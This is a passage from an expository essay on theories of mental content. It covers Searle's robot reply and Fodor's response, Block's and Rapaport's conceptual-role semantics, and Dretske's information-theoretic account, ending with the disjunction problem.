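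Searle first remarks that the robot reply implicitly gives up strong AI. If the robot understands and the computer on the desk does not, although both run programs on formal symbols, then understanding is not just a matter of running a program. It must also depend partly on the robot's causal relations with the outside world. This is a fair point against the formal account, but not against a causal theorist, who never said that the program was enough.

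Searle then imagines himself inside the robot's head in place of the computer. As before, he receives Chinese symbols and gives out others by following rules in English. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he gives out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. Suppose a dog runs up to the robot. The equipment turns the camera's image of the dog into a Chinese character and passes it to Searle. He follows the rule for it and hands out another character, which makes the robot's arm throw a stick. The dog has caused the first character, and that character has led to an action that suits dogs, but Searle has only matched one shape with another, and neither means anything to him.

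Philosophers have long mocked theories that explain seeing by a *homunculus*, a little man in the head who watches what comes in through the eyes. Searle says that he is the robot's homunculus, but doesn't know what is going on. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and program.

However good the camera is, it can only send the man symbols that the rules can deal with, and he can respond to them only by their shape. Fodor had made the same point with his demon at the computer's tape, in the paper that Searle cites here, but he thought that the cause of a symbol could still determine what it was about. Fodor would therefore expect the man to be unable to tell dogs from demons.

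Some of Searle's critics combined the replies. They imagined a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and that behaves indistinguishably from a person. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to say this robot had thoughts if we knew nothing more about it. But once we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols that meant nothing to him, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He says we ascribe thoughts to apes and dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. Once we knew about the man, he argues, we could explain what the robot does without ascribing thoughts to it.

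This argument needs more than the existence of another explanation. A complete account of a woman's neurons might also explain why she threw a stick without mentioning her thoughts, and nobody would conclude that she had none. Searle would answer that her neurons produce her thoughts, whereas the man's shuffling of symbols produces none in the robot, but that is the claim he was trying to establish.

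Two other commentators suggested that the man would not stay ignorant. Dennett asked what would happen if the robot were Searle's own body. Searle replied that it would depend on details Dennett had left out. If one of the rules told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon work out that the sign probably meant "pass the salt", and would be starting to learn Chinese. In other cases he would have no way of working it out. Bridgeman said that the man could learn if he had information with a known relationship to the outside world, and Searle agreed, adding that the man would then have more than a program. So Searle allows that a connection between a sign and the world can help give the sign a meaning for someone, provided that the person finds out about the connection.

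### Fodor's commentary

Fodor defended the robot reply in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980). He agreed with Searle that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality, but thought that the right causal links between a machine's symbols and things in the world would make up what was missing. What Searle had described was one kind of link, which ran through a man sitting in the robot's head. Fodor thought it unsurprising that this was the wrong kind, and complained that Searle had inferred from it that no kind would do. (He gave a different diagnosis of the room in 1991.)

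Fodor's complaint is easier to assess with an example from perception. Suppose a branch falls from a tree onto a man's head and makes him hallucinate a tree. The tree has caused his experience, but he isn't seeing the tree. We should infer that seeing requires a particular kind of causal route. It doesn't follow that trees never cause people to see them. Fodor thought meaning was similar. A character that doesn't come to mean dog when a dog causes it through a clerk with a rule book may still come to mean dog by some other route.

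Fodor could not say what the other route was, which weakens his reply. Stampe had faced the same difficulty with his example of a photograph of a twin.

Fodor also suggested thinking of a brain or a computer as operating on *interpreted* symbols, which already mean something even though the operations respond only to their form.

### Searle's answer to Fodor

Searle replied that he was not relying on one bad example, because the thought experiment works for any causal link. Even if the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung is causally connected with egg foo yung "in any way you like", the man in the room has no way of knowing this, and the symbol remains a meaningless squiggle to him. To interpret it he would need, for example, some awareness of the relation between the symbol and the food. A theory that includes this awareness is circular, because it explains intentionality by symbols, causes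 and intentionality.

Searle then posed a dilemma. Either the man learns from the causal link what the symbol means or he doesn't. If he doesn't, the link adds nothing to the interpretation of the symbol. If he does, the link matters only because it has produced an intentional content in him, which is neither the symbol nor its cause. Either way, Searle concluded, a symbol and its cause are not enough for intentionality.

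Fodor had said that the right kind of causal link existed, although he couldn't specify it. Searle replied that the right kind is whatever is sufficient to produce intentional content in the agent, such as a visual experience, a memory or a belief. This is true, but it doesn't help a causal theorist, because it relies on the notion that the theory is supposed to explain. On interpreted symbols, Searle asked who does the interpreting. He said that a computer, unlike a person, has no intentional content of its own, only what its users read into it.

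Searle gives his own view in his reply to critics who complained that he had not explained how the brain works. When he looks at a tree, light from the tree sets off a series of neural firings, which cause a visual experience whose content is that there is a tree there. He could have the same experience with no tree present if something else set off enough of the same activity in his brain. He concludes that the brain's activity determines what the experience is about, "in at least one important sense of 'content'", while the presence of the tree determines whether he is seeing or hallucinating. He adds that if he were a brain in a vat he could have exactly the mental states he has now, though most of them would be false. Putnam soon argued the opposite, that a brain that had always been in a vat could not even think about trees. Searle admitted that he didn't know how brains produce content,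 and thought that nobody else did either.

### Must the man know?

Fodor was right that one failed link does not show that every link would fail, and this is a sound criticism of what Searle had written about the robot. It is less effective against Searle's reply, where he argues that the man's ignorance doesn't depend on the kind of link. The man will still see only squiggles if the camera is changed, the equipment is faster or the robot has a long history of meeting dogs.

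It is also unclear why a man in the head should spoil the link. Haugeland, another of the commentators, imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them from firing. A demon who understands only English stimulates each neuron as the others would have done. Haugeland says that she would understand Chinese, and Searle agreed, saying that her neurons still had the right causal powers and just needed some help. In this case the connections in a person's head still do their job, even though they run through somebody who follows them without understanding. If Fodor thinks the man in the robot is different, he has to explain why.

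The same case is also a problem for Searle. Nobody would argue that the woman doesn't understand Chinese because the demon doesn't, but Searle concludes from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the robot has no thoughts. He can say that the woman's neurons have the right powers and the robot's parts don't. But he and Fodor disagree about whether a robot with the right connections has those powers, so he can't assume that it doesn't.

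Searle's memorising answer doesn't help him here either. It worked, so far as it did, because the man could memorise everything in the system. But if the meaning of "dog" depends on a connection with dogs, part of what matters is outside the man, whatever he memorises.

Searle's step from "the man can't interpret the symbol" to "the symbol has no content" therefore needs another premise, that a causal link gives a symbol meaning only if the agent grasps the link. This is plausible for the characters in the man's tray, because he looks at them as he would look at words on a page, and someone who can't connect those words with anything doesn't understand them. But the symbols in a causal theory are ones that a thinker thinks *with*. A woman thinking about dogs doesn't inspect the pattern of firing in her brain and work out that it stands for dogs, and she probably doesn't know the pattern exists.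 If she had to grasp the link between the pattern and dogs before the pattern could mean anything, she would need an earlier thought about dogs, and the same question would arise about that thought. A causal theorist can therefore say that the characters are the robot's symbols and not the man's, since he uses symbols of his own to think about squiggles.

Searle can answer that although the woman may know nothing about her neurons, she knows that she is thinking about dogs, and nothing in the story of the robot suggests that it knows anything similar. He would add that the regress is a problem only for people who think a symbol's content consists in its having an interpretation. He thinks instead that the brain produces states that are about things, as the stomach produces digestion, and that nobody has to interpret them.

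Fodor and Searle thus disagree about what sort of fact meaning is. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if he dies abroad and she hasn't heard, so nothing in her has to change. Grief does require something to happen in her. Fodor treats a symbol's being about dogs as more like being a widow. Once the right relation to dogs holds, the symbol is about dogs, and there is no further content for the relation to produce. The second half of Searle's dilemma assumes there is such content, so it has no force against someone who thinks of meaning this way. Searle treats meaning as more like grief, in that a relation to something outside could cause it but could not be what it consists in.

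The Chinese Room doesn't settle which of these views is right, because Searle's description of the case tells us only what the man knows. To draw a conclusion about what the robot's symbols mean, we have to assume that symbols have meaning only if someone understands them. Fodor could reject that assumption, but he still had to say which relation to dogs makes a symbol mean dog. A reliable causal relation could not be enough, because a thermometer has one to the temperature, and he did not want to say that it has thoughts about the temperature.

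## 1977 to 1992: content from a symbol's role inside the system

A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't reason with the reading or act on it. Inner-role theorists think this is why thermometers have no thoughts. On their view, a symbol has content because of the part it plays in a system that perceives, reasons and makes decisions. Ned Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) distinguishes a weak version of this view from a strong one. In the weak version, a state must have such a role to have any content, which a causal theorist could accept. In the strong version, the role also determines what that content is, so "dog" means dog, and not fox, because of what it does in the thinker's head.

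The idea grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the meaning of a word is its use. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars compared language to a game that people enter by observing things, play by drawing inferences and leave by acting. Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman revived the view in the 1970s. Computer scientists separately developed a similar idea, which they called procedural semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates the scripts in Schank's story program to procedural semantics.

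### "And" and "kiwi"

Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) gives the definition that most later writers discuss. A symbol's total causal role is everything that causes it to occur and everything that its occurring causes. Its *conceptual role* is the part of this that belongs to reasoning, deciding and the like. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes the causes and effects that have to do with human dinners but leaves out any amusement herring give to penguins. Similarly, if happy thoughts strengthened the immune system, that effect would not be part of their content. A symbol's role includes what it would cause in other circumstances as well as what it does cause. Sentences have roles in inference, and a word's role is what it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

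The view works best for logical words. Suppose that a woman's language of thought contains the symbol "#", which joins sentences, and that she tends to reason as follows, whatever sentences take the places of *p* and *q*:

- from *p* and *q*, held separately, she infers *p* # *q*;
- from *p* # *q* she infers *p*;
- from *p* # *q* she infers *q*.

Her "#" means *and*. If it meant *or*, she would infer "the dog is hungry # the gate is open" from "the dog is hungry" alone, but she would not infer "the dog is hungry" from the joined sentence. The rules specify only which sentences can be inferred from which others, so they explain the meaning of "#" without assuming it. This symbol is harder for a causal theory to explain, because dogs can cause tokens of "dog", but there is no object for "and" to stand for.

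Block treats "if" in the same way. Someone who believes "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" tends to infer that Felix is an animal when she learns that he is a cat. If she learns that he isn't an animal, she will conclude that he isn't a cat. If she wonders whether he is an animal, she will try to find out whether he is a cat.

The role of "kiwi" is harder to specify. For someone who knows a little about birds, "that is a kiwi" leads to "that is a bird" and "that is flightless", and then to the thought that a low fence will keep it in. If she was hoping to photograph a bird in the air, it also leads her to put the camera away. (The symbol for the fruit has a different role, which involves "fruit".) But "emu" is also linked to "bird" and "flightless", so the role of "kiwi" must include more than those two links. To tell the symbols apart, an inner-role theorist has to add that kiwis are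 small, or that they come from New Zealand, and a person could think about kiwis without knowing these facts. Block makes the same point about cats and dogs, arguing that if only inferences that hold by definition counted, "cat" and "dog" would mean the same.

Block thinks an inner-role account has the advantage of not needing definitions. Fodor had argued that people learn a word by guessing its definition in terms they already have. Since hardly any words have such definitions, he concluded that people must be born with symbols for most of what they can think about, presumably including zippers and mesons. Block recalls his first physics course, where he met "force", "mass", "energy" and "momentum" all at once, and nobody could define them in words he already knew. He learned how they were related to one another and how to use them to get the right numbers. On an inner-role account, that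 is enough to have learned what they mean.

### Where the links stop

Three imaginary machines run the same program, in which "kiwi" is linked to "bird", "flightless" and other symbols. The first sits on a desk, and a clerk types in the symbols that a camera would have supplied. The second is inside a robot with a camera and legs, but engineers have always fed the camera artificial signals, and the robot has never been near a bird. The third is inside an identical robot that has received the same signals from real kiwis in a New Zealand forest.

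On a purely formal account, all three have the same thoughts, because the program alone determines what they think. A *short-armed* inner-role account adds the links from the senses to the symbols and from the symbols to movement, but nothing outside the body, so the two robots can share a content that the machine on the desk lacks. On a *long-armed* account, the role extends to kiwis themselves, so only the robot in the forest has thoughts about them.

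Harman's roles are long-armed, meaning that they extend beyond the skin. For him, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red things. Block raises the case of a space traveller who lands in a sea of Putnam's XYZ and radios home that he is surrounded by water. The traveller's perceptions at that moment connect his word with XYZ, which would make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he says that the role depends on what the traveller normally uses the word for. To explain how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, he includes the role that "elm" has for experts. Block objects that Harman is rebuilding a theory of reference inside his roles. Cutting the roles off at the skin would leave short-armed roles plus a theory of reference, and Block suspects that this differs only verbally from Harman's view.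 The objection seems right, and it means that Harman has to say which contacts with the world are normal, a difficulty Stampe also faced.

### Two thoughts of the same thing

Cicero's other name was Tully. Someone who doesn't know this can believe that Cicero orates and doubt that Tully does, although the two names connect her with the same man. Field's theory of 1977, which Block describes, gives an exact statement of the difference. Two sentences *A* and *B* have the same role for a person if and only if, for every other sentence *C*, she would think them equally probable given *C*:

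P(*A* | *C*) = P(*B* | *C*)

Given "Cicero orates every morning", someone who doesn't know that Cicero is Tully is certain of "Cicero orates", but she may think "Tully orates" no more likely than before. "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" therefore have different roles, because their probabilities differ given the same sentence.

A theory that considers only a symbol's connections to things outside the thinker has no obvious way to make this distinction, and the distinction affects what people do. Block points out that he will jump out of the way if he thinks "I am in danger of being run over", but if he believes he is Napoleon, he may stay where he is while thinking "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". The difficulty also arises for properties. By a law of physics, a metal's electrical and thermal conductivity rise and fall together. If a symbol's content depended only on lawful connections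 with the world, it would be hard to say which of the two a physicist was thinking about. Her inferences could settle it, since one thought leads her to expect changes in a current and the other changes in the flow of heat.

Harman calculated that, under Field's definition, someone with thirty pieces of evidence to consider would need about a billion probabilities, roughly one for each combination. The definition therefore describes an ideal reasoner. If inner-role theorists look at actual reasoning instead, they have to decide whether common fallacies help determine meaning. A gambler who thinks black is due after a run of red has a mistaken belief about chance, and it would be odd to conclude that he means something else by "chance".

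Block takes an example of the same problem from Kripke. Suppose someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. She may mean addition and have made a mistake, or she may mean a function that matches addition except for this pair of numbers, in which case she is right. Some philosophers reply that if she meant addition, she would be disposed to correct herself, but others doubt that two people who mean different functions must differ in their dispositions. Inner-role theorists thus face their own version of the fox at dusk, because they must separate the inferences that fix a symbol's content from the mistaken ones.

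### Block's two factors

A symbol's role inside the system doesn't determine what the symbol is about. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth have symbols with all the same inner roles, but their word "water" refers to different liquids. Fodor made a similar objection to a computer-based version of the view, in which the meaning of a sentence was a procedure for manipulating symbols. He compared this to saying that "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means *find out whether a certain library book contains the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo"*, which would connect the question to more words but not to Napoleon.

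Block, like Field, Colin McGinn and Brian Loar, answers that meaning has two factors. The internal factor is the short-armed role. The external factor is what the symbol refers to, or what would make the sentence true, and a causal theory can supply it. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ only in role, while the thoughts of Oscar and his twin differ only in the external factor. Block replies to Fodor that the procedures were never supposed to determine what the sentence was about.

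This is a good answer, but it no longer competes with causal theories on their central question. A two-factor theorist needs a causal theory to explain why "dog" is about dogs. Block acknowledged this, and he also thought the causal theories available at the time had serious problems.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds the factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. In his encyclopedia entry, Block answers that this question arises for anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions, whether or not they treat them as parts of meaning. His 1986 paper contains a better reply, that a word's role determines *how* it refers, though not *what* it refers to. If historians discovered that Moses had been a travelling Egyptian fig merchant who made up the stories about himself, we would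 say that Moses hadn't done those things, not that he hadn't existed. According to Block, this is a fact about how we think with names, and it makes a causal theory of names true. Likewise, "water" has the role of a word for whatever liquid the speaker's community has around it. If so, a sentence with the role of "water is greenish" could hardly be about prime numbers.

### Holism

The problem was that nobody could say which of the links of "kiwi" count toward its content. If they all do, the content of each symbol depends on everything else the person believes, a view known as *holism*. Suppose Ann learns that kiwis sleep during the day. Her symbol gains a link, so its content changes, and her thoughts about kiwis are no longer about quite the same thing as before. If Ben still believes that kiwis sleep at night, he and Ann don't really disagree, because their symbols differ in content.

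In 1991 Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, drew the general conclusion that if holism is true, no two people ever share a belief, translation is impossible and nobody can change her mind. They developed the argument in a book the following year. Holism would also be bad for psychology, since a generalisation about people who believe that there is a dog nearby would apply to one person at most. A causal theory avoids these consequences, because kiwis can be connected with a symbol in both a child and an ornithologist even if the two have very different beliefs about kiwis.

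An inner-role theorist can try to count only some of the links, and Fodor and Lepore argued that this fails too. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together, which is why people can understand phrases they have never met before. But someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow", so that inference must be left out of the meaning. The obvious solution is to keep only the *analytic* inferences, which hold because of meaning alone, such as the one from "brown cow" to "cow". But W. V. Quine had argued in the 1950s that no principled line separates truths of meaning from other well-established beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore thought he was probably right. Boghossian's *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* quotes their conclusion that, if Quine was right, conceptual role semantics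 is false.

Block offers two ways out. One is to choose the links on some other basis. Christopher Peacocke picks the inferences that a thinker finds compelling in a basic way, and Paul Horwich picks the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Both suggestions work for "and", but it is hard to believe that any inference about kiwis is compelling in this way. The other way out is to settle for similarity of meaning. Decision theorists replaced the division between believing and not believing with degrees of belief, and Block thinks psychologists could likewise use degrees of similarity in meaning. Ann's "kiwi" and Ben's would then be close enough for most purposes. To compare the two roles, however, we have to match Ann's "bird" with Ben's "bird", and these symbols have only similar roles too, so the comparison needs a fixed point. Links to the senses might supply one, but not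 for everybody. Fodor's example was Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood and could still think, as anyone else can, that water tastes great. Block replies that the external factor covers this case, since she was thinking of the same stuff as everyone else, but this reply again depends on the causal theory.

### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, wanted no external factor and didn't mind holism. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988) he agrees with Searle that understanding a language takes semantics, but argues that this semantics is itself symbol manipulation, so a computer can have it. He sets out the reasoning in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002). Semantics relates symbols to their interpretations, and a thinker can use an interpretation only if she has it in mind. The word and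 its interpretation are then both items in one system, and Rapaport calls relations between such items syntax. We understand one set of symbols by means of another that we already understand. This has to end somewhere, and he thinks it ends with symbols that we understand simply by being used to working with them.

His example is Cassie, a computer model of a mind, built as a large network of linked nodes. When Cassie hears the word "round", she connects it with a node, and the meaning of the node is its place in the network. If she learns that round things have curved surfaces, the node means more. A symbol with few links means very little. A patient can carry a message from his doctor to his dentist without understanding it, because only the doctor and the dentist can link it to other things they know.

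Rapaport accepts some of the consequences that Fodor and Lepore thought absurd. He says that no two people ever mean exactly the same thing, and neither does one person at two different times. People still understand each other because their networks overlap and because they can talk until they have cleared up a misunderstanding. He also denies that "brown cow" is a problem, because the role of "brown" already includes every belief in which it occurs, such as the belief that brown cows are dangerous, so the phrase adds nothing that was missing from its parts. This preserves the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts. But the principle was supposed to explain how people understand phrases that are new to them, and it can't do that if the meanings of the words already contain the phrase.

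Rapaport thinks Searle's Chinese Room leaves out too much. He argues that the Chinese symbols would have meaning if they belonged to a large enough network that the system used for thinking and that included its own representations of hamburgers. Block defends the systems reply on similar grounds. He distinguishes simulating someone's thinking from having the same processes. A modern physicist can work out what Aristotle would have said about a moving body, but he can't reason as Aristotle did, because he can't help noticing a distinction between average and instantaneous speed that Aristotle missed. Block says that if the symbols in the room have the same roles as in a Chinese speaker, the system understands Chinese, and that Searle's argument is persuasive because such a system is so hard to imagine. In 1978 Block had objected to the view that mental states consist in causal roles by imagining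 the people of China telephoning one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons. By 1986 he thought this objection was strong for pain and other experiences, but that thoughts might be a matter of role.

Rapaport's case did not satisfy Searle's defenders. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, argues that it convinces only people who already accept strong AI. Jason Ford later complained that Rapaport and Searle meant different things by "syntax" and "semantics", and Rapaport (2010) replied that Ford had misunderstood him.

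Rapaport and Searle share a premise, that a link with the outside world adds nothing to a thinker's understanding unless she knows of it. Rapaport grants that Cassie's symbols may have links with things outside her, but says that she has no access to these links, so they can't help to explain how she understands. Searle concludes that the robot understands nothing, while Rapaport concludes that understanding doesn't need the links. Fodor can reject the premise. He can also ask what makes Cassie's symbol about round things, if not a link with them. Rapaport cites Rudolf Carnap's example of a railway map without names, on which one can identify each station by its connections alone. But such a map fits any railway with the same layout, and if the layout is symmetrical, its reader can't tell one end of the line from the other.

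## 1981 to 1984: Dretske's information theory and the disjunction problem

Carnap's map is a map of one railway rather than another only if something ties it to that railway. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske, a colleague of Stampe's at the University of Wisconsin, developed the idea that information ties a mind to the things it thinks about.

Cognitive scientists often regarded information as something that minds create when they interpret events that mean nothing in themselves. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, objected that this view takes for granted the ability to interpret, which a theory of the mind ought to explain. He held that there was information in the world before there were minds. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in a wood, and light from a distant star about what the star is made of, whether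 or not anyone looks.

### How much and what

Dretske began with the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon had developed for engineers in the 1940s. The theory measures information by how many possibilities an event rules out. If *n* outcomes are equally likely, the one that occurs generates log₂ *n* bits, so throwing a die generates about 2.6 bits. Adams (2003), in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, gives the example of a firm that chooses Susan from eight equally likely candidates, which generates 3 bits. If a clerk then writes "Susan" on the employment form because the firm chose her, the form carries those 3 bits. If he writes "Tony" by mistake, the form still shows one of eight possible names, but it carries no information about whom the firm chose.

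Shannon's theory measures how much information a signal carries, but not what the information is. A coin landing heads and a baby being a girl each generate about one bit. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, suggests that this is one reason why psychologists, who mainly want to know what mental states are about, had largely stopped using the theory. Dretske kept the theory's central idea, that a signal carries information about a source only if it depends on the source, and added his own account of what the information is. Chater argues that Shannon's theory itself therefore contributes little to Dretske's account.

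### The definition

According to Dretske, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *s* is a thing, *F* is a property, and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that the tank contains petrol is 1. The condition on the right excludes cases where the signal adds nothing because what the receiver knows already made it certain that *s* was *F*.

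Dretske's chess example shows the role of *k* most clearly. A player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on one square gets the information that it is on a second square only if she already knows that it must be on one of the two. This may seem to violate naturalism, since knowledge is the kind of state the theory is supposed to explain. Dretske answers that each thing the receiver knows came from earlier information, to which the same definition applies, and so on back to signals for which *k* is empty.

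The probabilities have to reflect a lawful connection. If the temperature is 72°F in two houses, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would have read 72 whatever the temperature was in the other house. Suppose all the balls in a shop just happen to be plastic. A state in a customer's brain that depends on a ball's being round could carry the information that the ball is round without carrying the information that it is plastic. Beliefs are like this too, since a person can believe that a ball is round without believing that it is plastic. Dretske concluded that even thermometers and voltmeters have a degree of intentionality.

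But information, unlike the content of a belief, can't be false. If the probability that *s* is *F* is 1, then *s* is *F*. Dretske wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Information is like Grice's natural meaning in this respect, and it can't account for the mistake of the woman who takes a fox for a dog.

### Why the probability must be 1

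Dretske gave three reasons for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal might then make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is hungry. If these are independent, the probability that it is a hungry dog is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not both together.

A lower threshold would also mean that information could disappear as people pass it on. Dretske held that if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries the information that *A*. He called this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a copy loses nothing. If each link in a chain made the one before it only 0.91 probable, the probability of the original fact could fall to about 0.83 after two links and below a half after eight.

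Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would cut the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones can't know from this alone that it is red, so Dretske saw no reason to say she has the information that it is.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, called the demand for a probability of 1 a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. The worry is that hardly anything is that reliable. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the wires, so under this requirement no reading would carry information about the voltage. Dretske replied that we don't count such possibilities, just as we call a refrigerator empty although it contains air, because air doesn't count as a thing for that purpose. He called the stable background of a signal its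 *channel conditions*, and set the probability that they fail at 0.

It is hard to say which possibilities belong to the background. In another of Dretske's examples, someone sees Jimmy come through the door but can't tell him from his twin Johnny. As long as it might have been Johnny, the observer doesn't have the information that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Dretske admitted that choosing the background is partly a practical matter, and argued that the same is true of our ordinary concept of knowledge. But Chater concludes that the information a signal carries is always relative to an idealisation that somebody has chosen. This may be acceptable in a theory of knowledge, but it is a serious problem for a theory of content, because a person who chooses an idealisation already has thoughts about things.

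### One content out of many

A signal that carries one piece of information carries many others. If it carries the information that something is a square, it also carries the information that the thing is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. If the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske says that the information about the button is *nested* in the information about the bell. But someone can believe that the bell is ringing without having any belief about the button, so a belief must have a more definite content than a signal does.

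Dretske's solution was that a state's content is the most specific information it carries. In the chapter reprinted as *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) says that a state carries the information that *s* is *F* in *digital form* if it carries no information about *s* beyond what is nested in *s*'s being *F*, and that it carries all its less specific information in *analog form*. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information digitally, but a photograph carries it in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like.

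Dretske illustrates the step from one form to the other with a speedometer that registers 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles an hour, and controls four tones that tell a novice driver which gear to use. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49. When the car is doing 43, the speedometer carries more than 6 bits of information about its speed, but the tone carries only 2, since it is consistent with 25 of the 100 speeds. The same tone would sound at 32, so the device sorts the two speeds into one class by losing the difference between them. Dretske thinks that all recognition involves a loss of this kind.

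Dretske compares perception to the speedometer and belief to the tone. A child with sharp eyes may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher. But the child doesn't yet believe it is a daffodil, because she has no inner state that responds to daffodils as such and ignores their differences in size, angle and light. Learning the concept means developing such a state.

Cohen's *Information and Content*, a survey of theories of this type, gives the exact condition for beliefs. A state has the content that *p* if and only if it carries the information that *p* and carries no other information in which the information that *p* is nested. A belief caused by the ringing is about the bell rather than the button, because information about the button is nested in information about the bell. The reverse is not true, since someone can press the button of a broken bell.

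The condition doesn't work for properties that always go together, such as a metal's electrical and thermal conductivity, because information about each is nested in information about the other. Dretske accepted that no state could have one of these properties as its content without the other. Cohen points out that the condition actually excludes both. The definition of digital form allows both, but it implies that a physicist who is thinking about a metal's electrical conductivity is also thinking about its thermal conductivity.

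### Ninety-five dogs and five foxes

Suppose that 500 animals come into a woman's garden in a year, of which 400 are cats, 95 are dogs and 5 are foxes. She has an inner state that occurs whenever she sees one of the dogs or foxes, and never when she sees a cat. Suppose also that each animal is equally likely to be the next one she sees, and that these proportions are not accidental.

| What the animal is | Probability before the state occurs | Probability given the state |
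|---|---|---|
| A dog | 95/500 = 0.19 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| A fox | 5/500 = 0.01 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| A dog or a fox | 100/500 = 0.20 | 100/100 = 1 |

On Dretske's definition, the state doesn't carry the information that there is a dog in the garden, even on the 95 occasions when there is one. It carries only the information that there is a dog or a fox. If this is the most specific information it carries, its content is that there is a dog or a fox, and the state is true every time it occurs. The theory therefore implies that the woman made no mistake about the five foxes, although we wanted to say that she had mistaken them for dogs.

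Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would allow for error, but what the woman means by "dog" would then depend on how many foxes live nearby, which is hard to believe. With five foxes, the state would carry the "information" that there is a dog, and the foxes would cause errors. If 20 foxes had visited the garden, the probability of a dog given the state would have been 95/115, or about 0.83, and the same woman with the same brain would have been thinking about dogs-or-foxes.

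Fodor made this difficulty famous in "Semantics, Wisconsin Style", a paper whose title refers to the university where Stampe and Dretske worked. To explain error, a causal theorist would naturally say that "dog" means dog because of its connection with dogs, and that a token with some other cause is false. Fodor calls such tokens "wild". But if foxes sometimes cause "dog", then "dog" correlates better with the presence of a dog or a fox than with that of a dog. If correlation determines content, "dog" means *dog or fox*, and the token caused by a fox is true. This is called the *disjunction problem* because a disjunction is a statement or property formed with "or".

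Dretske could not easily reply that only actual causes count, because, as Fodor notes, he had argued for a similar conclusion about Putnam's water. Suppose a planet has both H2O and XYZ, and someone there learns "water" only from samples of XYZ. Dretske held that her "water" beliefs are about H2O or XYZ, because H2O would have caused the same response if she had encountered it.

Fodor thought the problem extended beyond Dretske's formula. If what makes a symbol true is also what causes it, then the symbol is true whenever it occurs, because its cause exists.

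### Four kinds of unwanted cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the causes that a theory must keep out of the meaning of "dog" into four kinds:

1. *Look-alikes*, such as foxes in bad light, wolves that resemble German shepherds, and stuffed or papier-mâché dogs.
2. *Direct interference with the brain*, such as a dose of LSD, a set of electrodes, a tumour or a random fluctuation in the neurons.
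3. *Questions and associated thoughts*, such as the question what kind of animal Fido is.
4. *Links in the causal chain*, such as the image on the retina, or vibrations in the eardrum and in the small bones behind it.

A theory that explained every mistake would still not deal with all of these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its notes, the person who thinks of a dog when she hears the question about Fido believes nothing false, but we still need a reason why "dog" doesn't mean *dog or question about Fido*. The links in the causal chain pose a different kind of problem, because they are present whenever someone correctly recognises a dog by sight.

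Dretske's answer about the links, as Adams explains, was that a distant object can usually affect us by many routes. A dog produces one retinal image from the front, another from the side and a third at a distance, and any of them may cause the symbol "dog". The symbol therefore carries the information that there is a dog, but not that any particular one of these images has occurred. For cases with only one route, Dretske added the idea of *primary representation*. A state represents one property in a primary way, relative to a second, if its information about the second depends on the connection between the two properties but its information about the first does not. A sound informs me about the button of my doorbell only because the ringing depends on the button, but it could inform me about the ringing even if the bell had no button.

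The answer about many routes has a gap, because although "dog" may not carry information about any single image, it does carry the information that *one or another* of these images has occurred. Dretske could reject this as a disjunction and not a proper content, but *dog or fox* is a disjunction too, and he needs a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on already knowing what "dog" means. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined eight basic theories that explain content purely by causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could explain why a symbol means dog and not dog-or-fox, and some could explain why it means the dog and not an earlier or later link in the causal chain, but none could explain both.

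### The learning period

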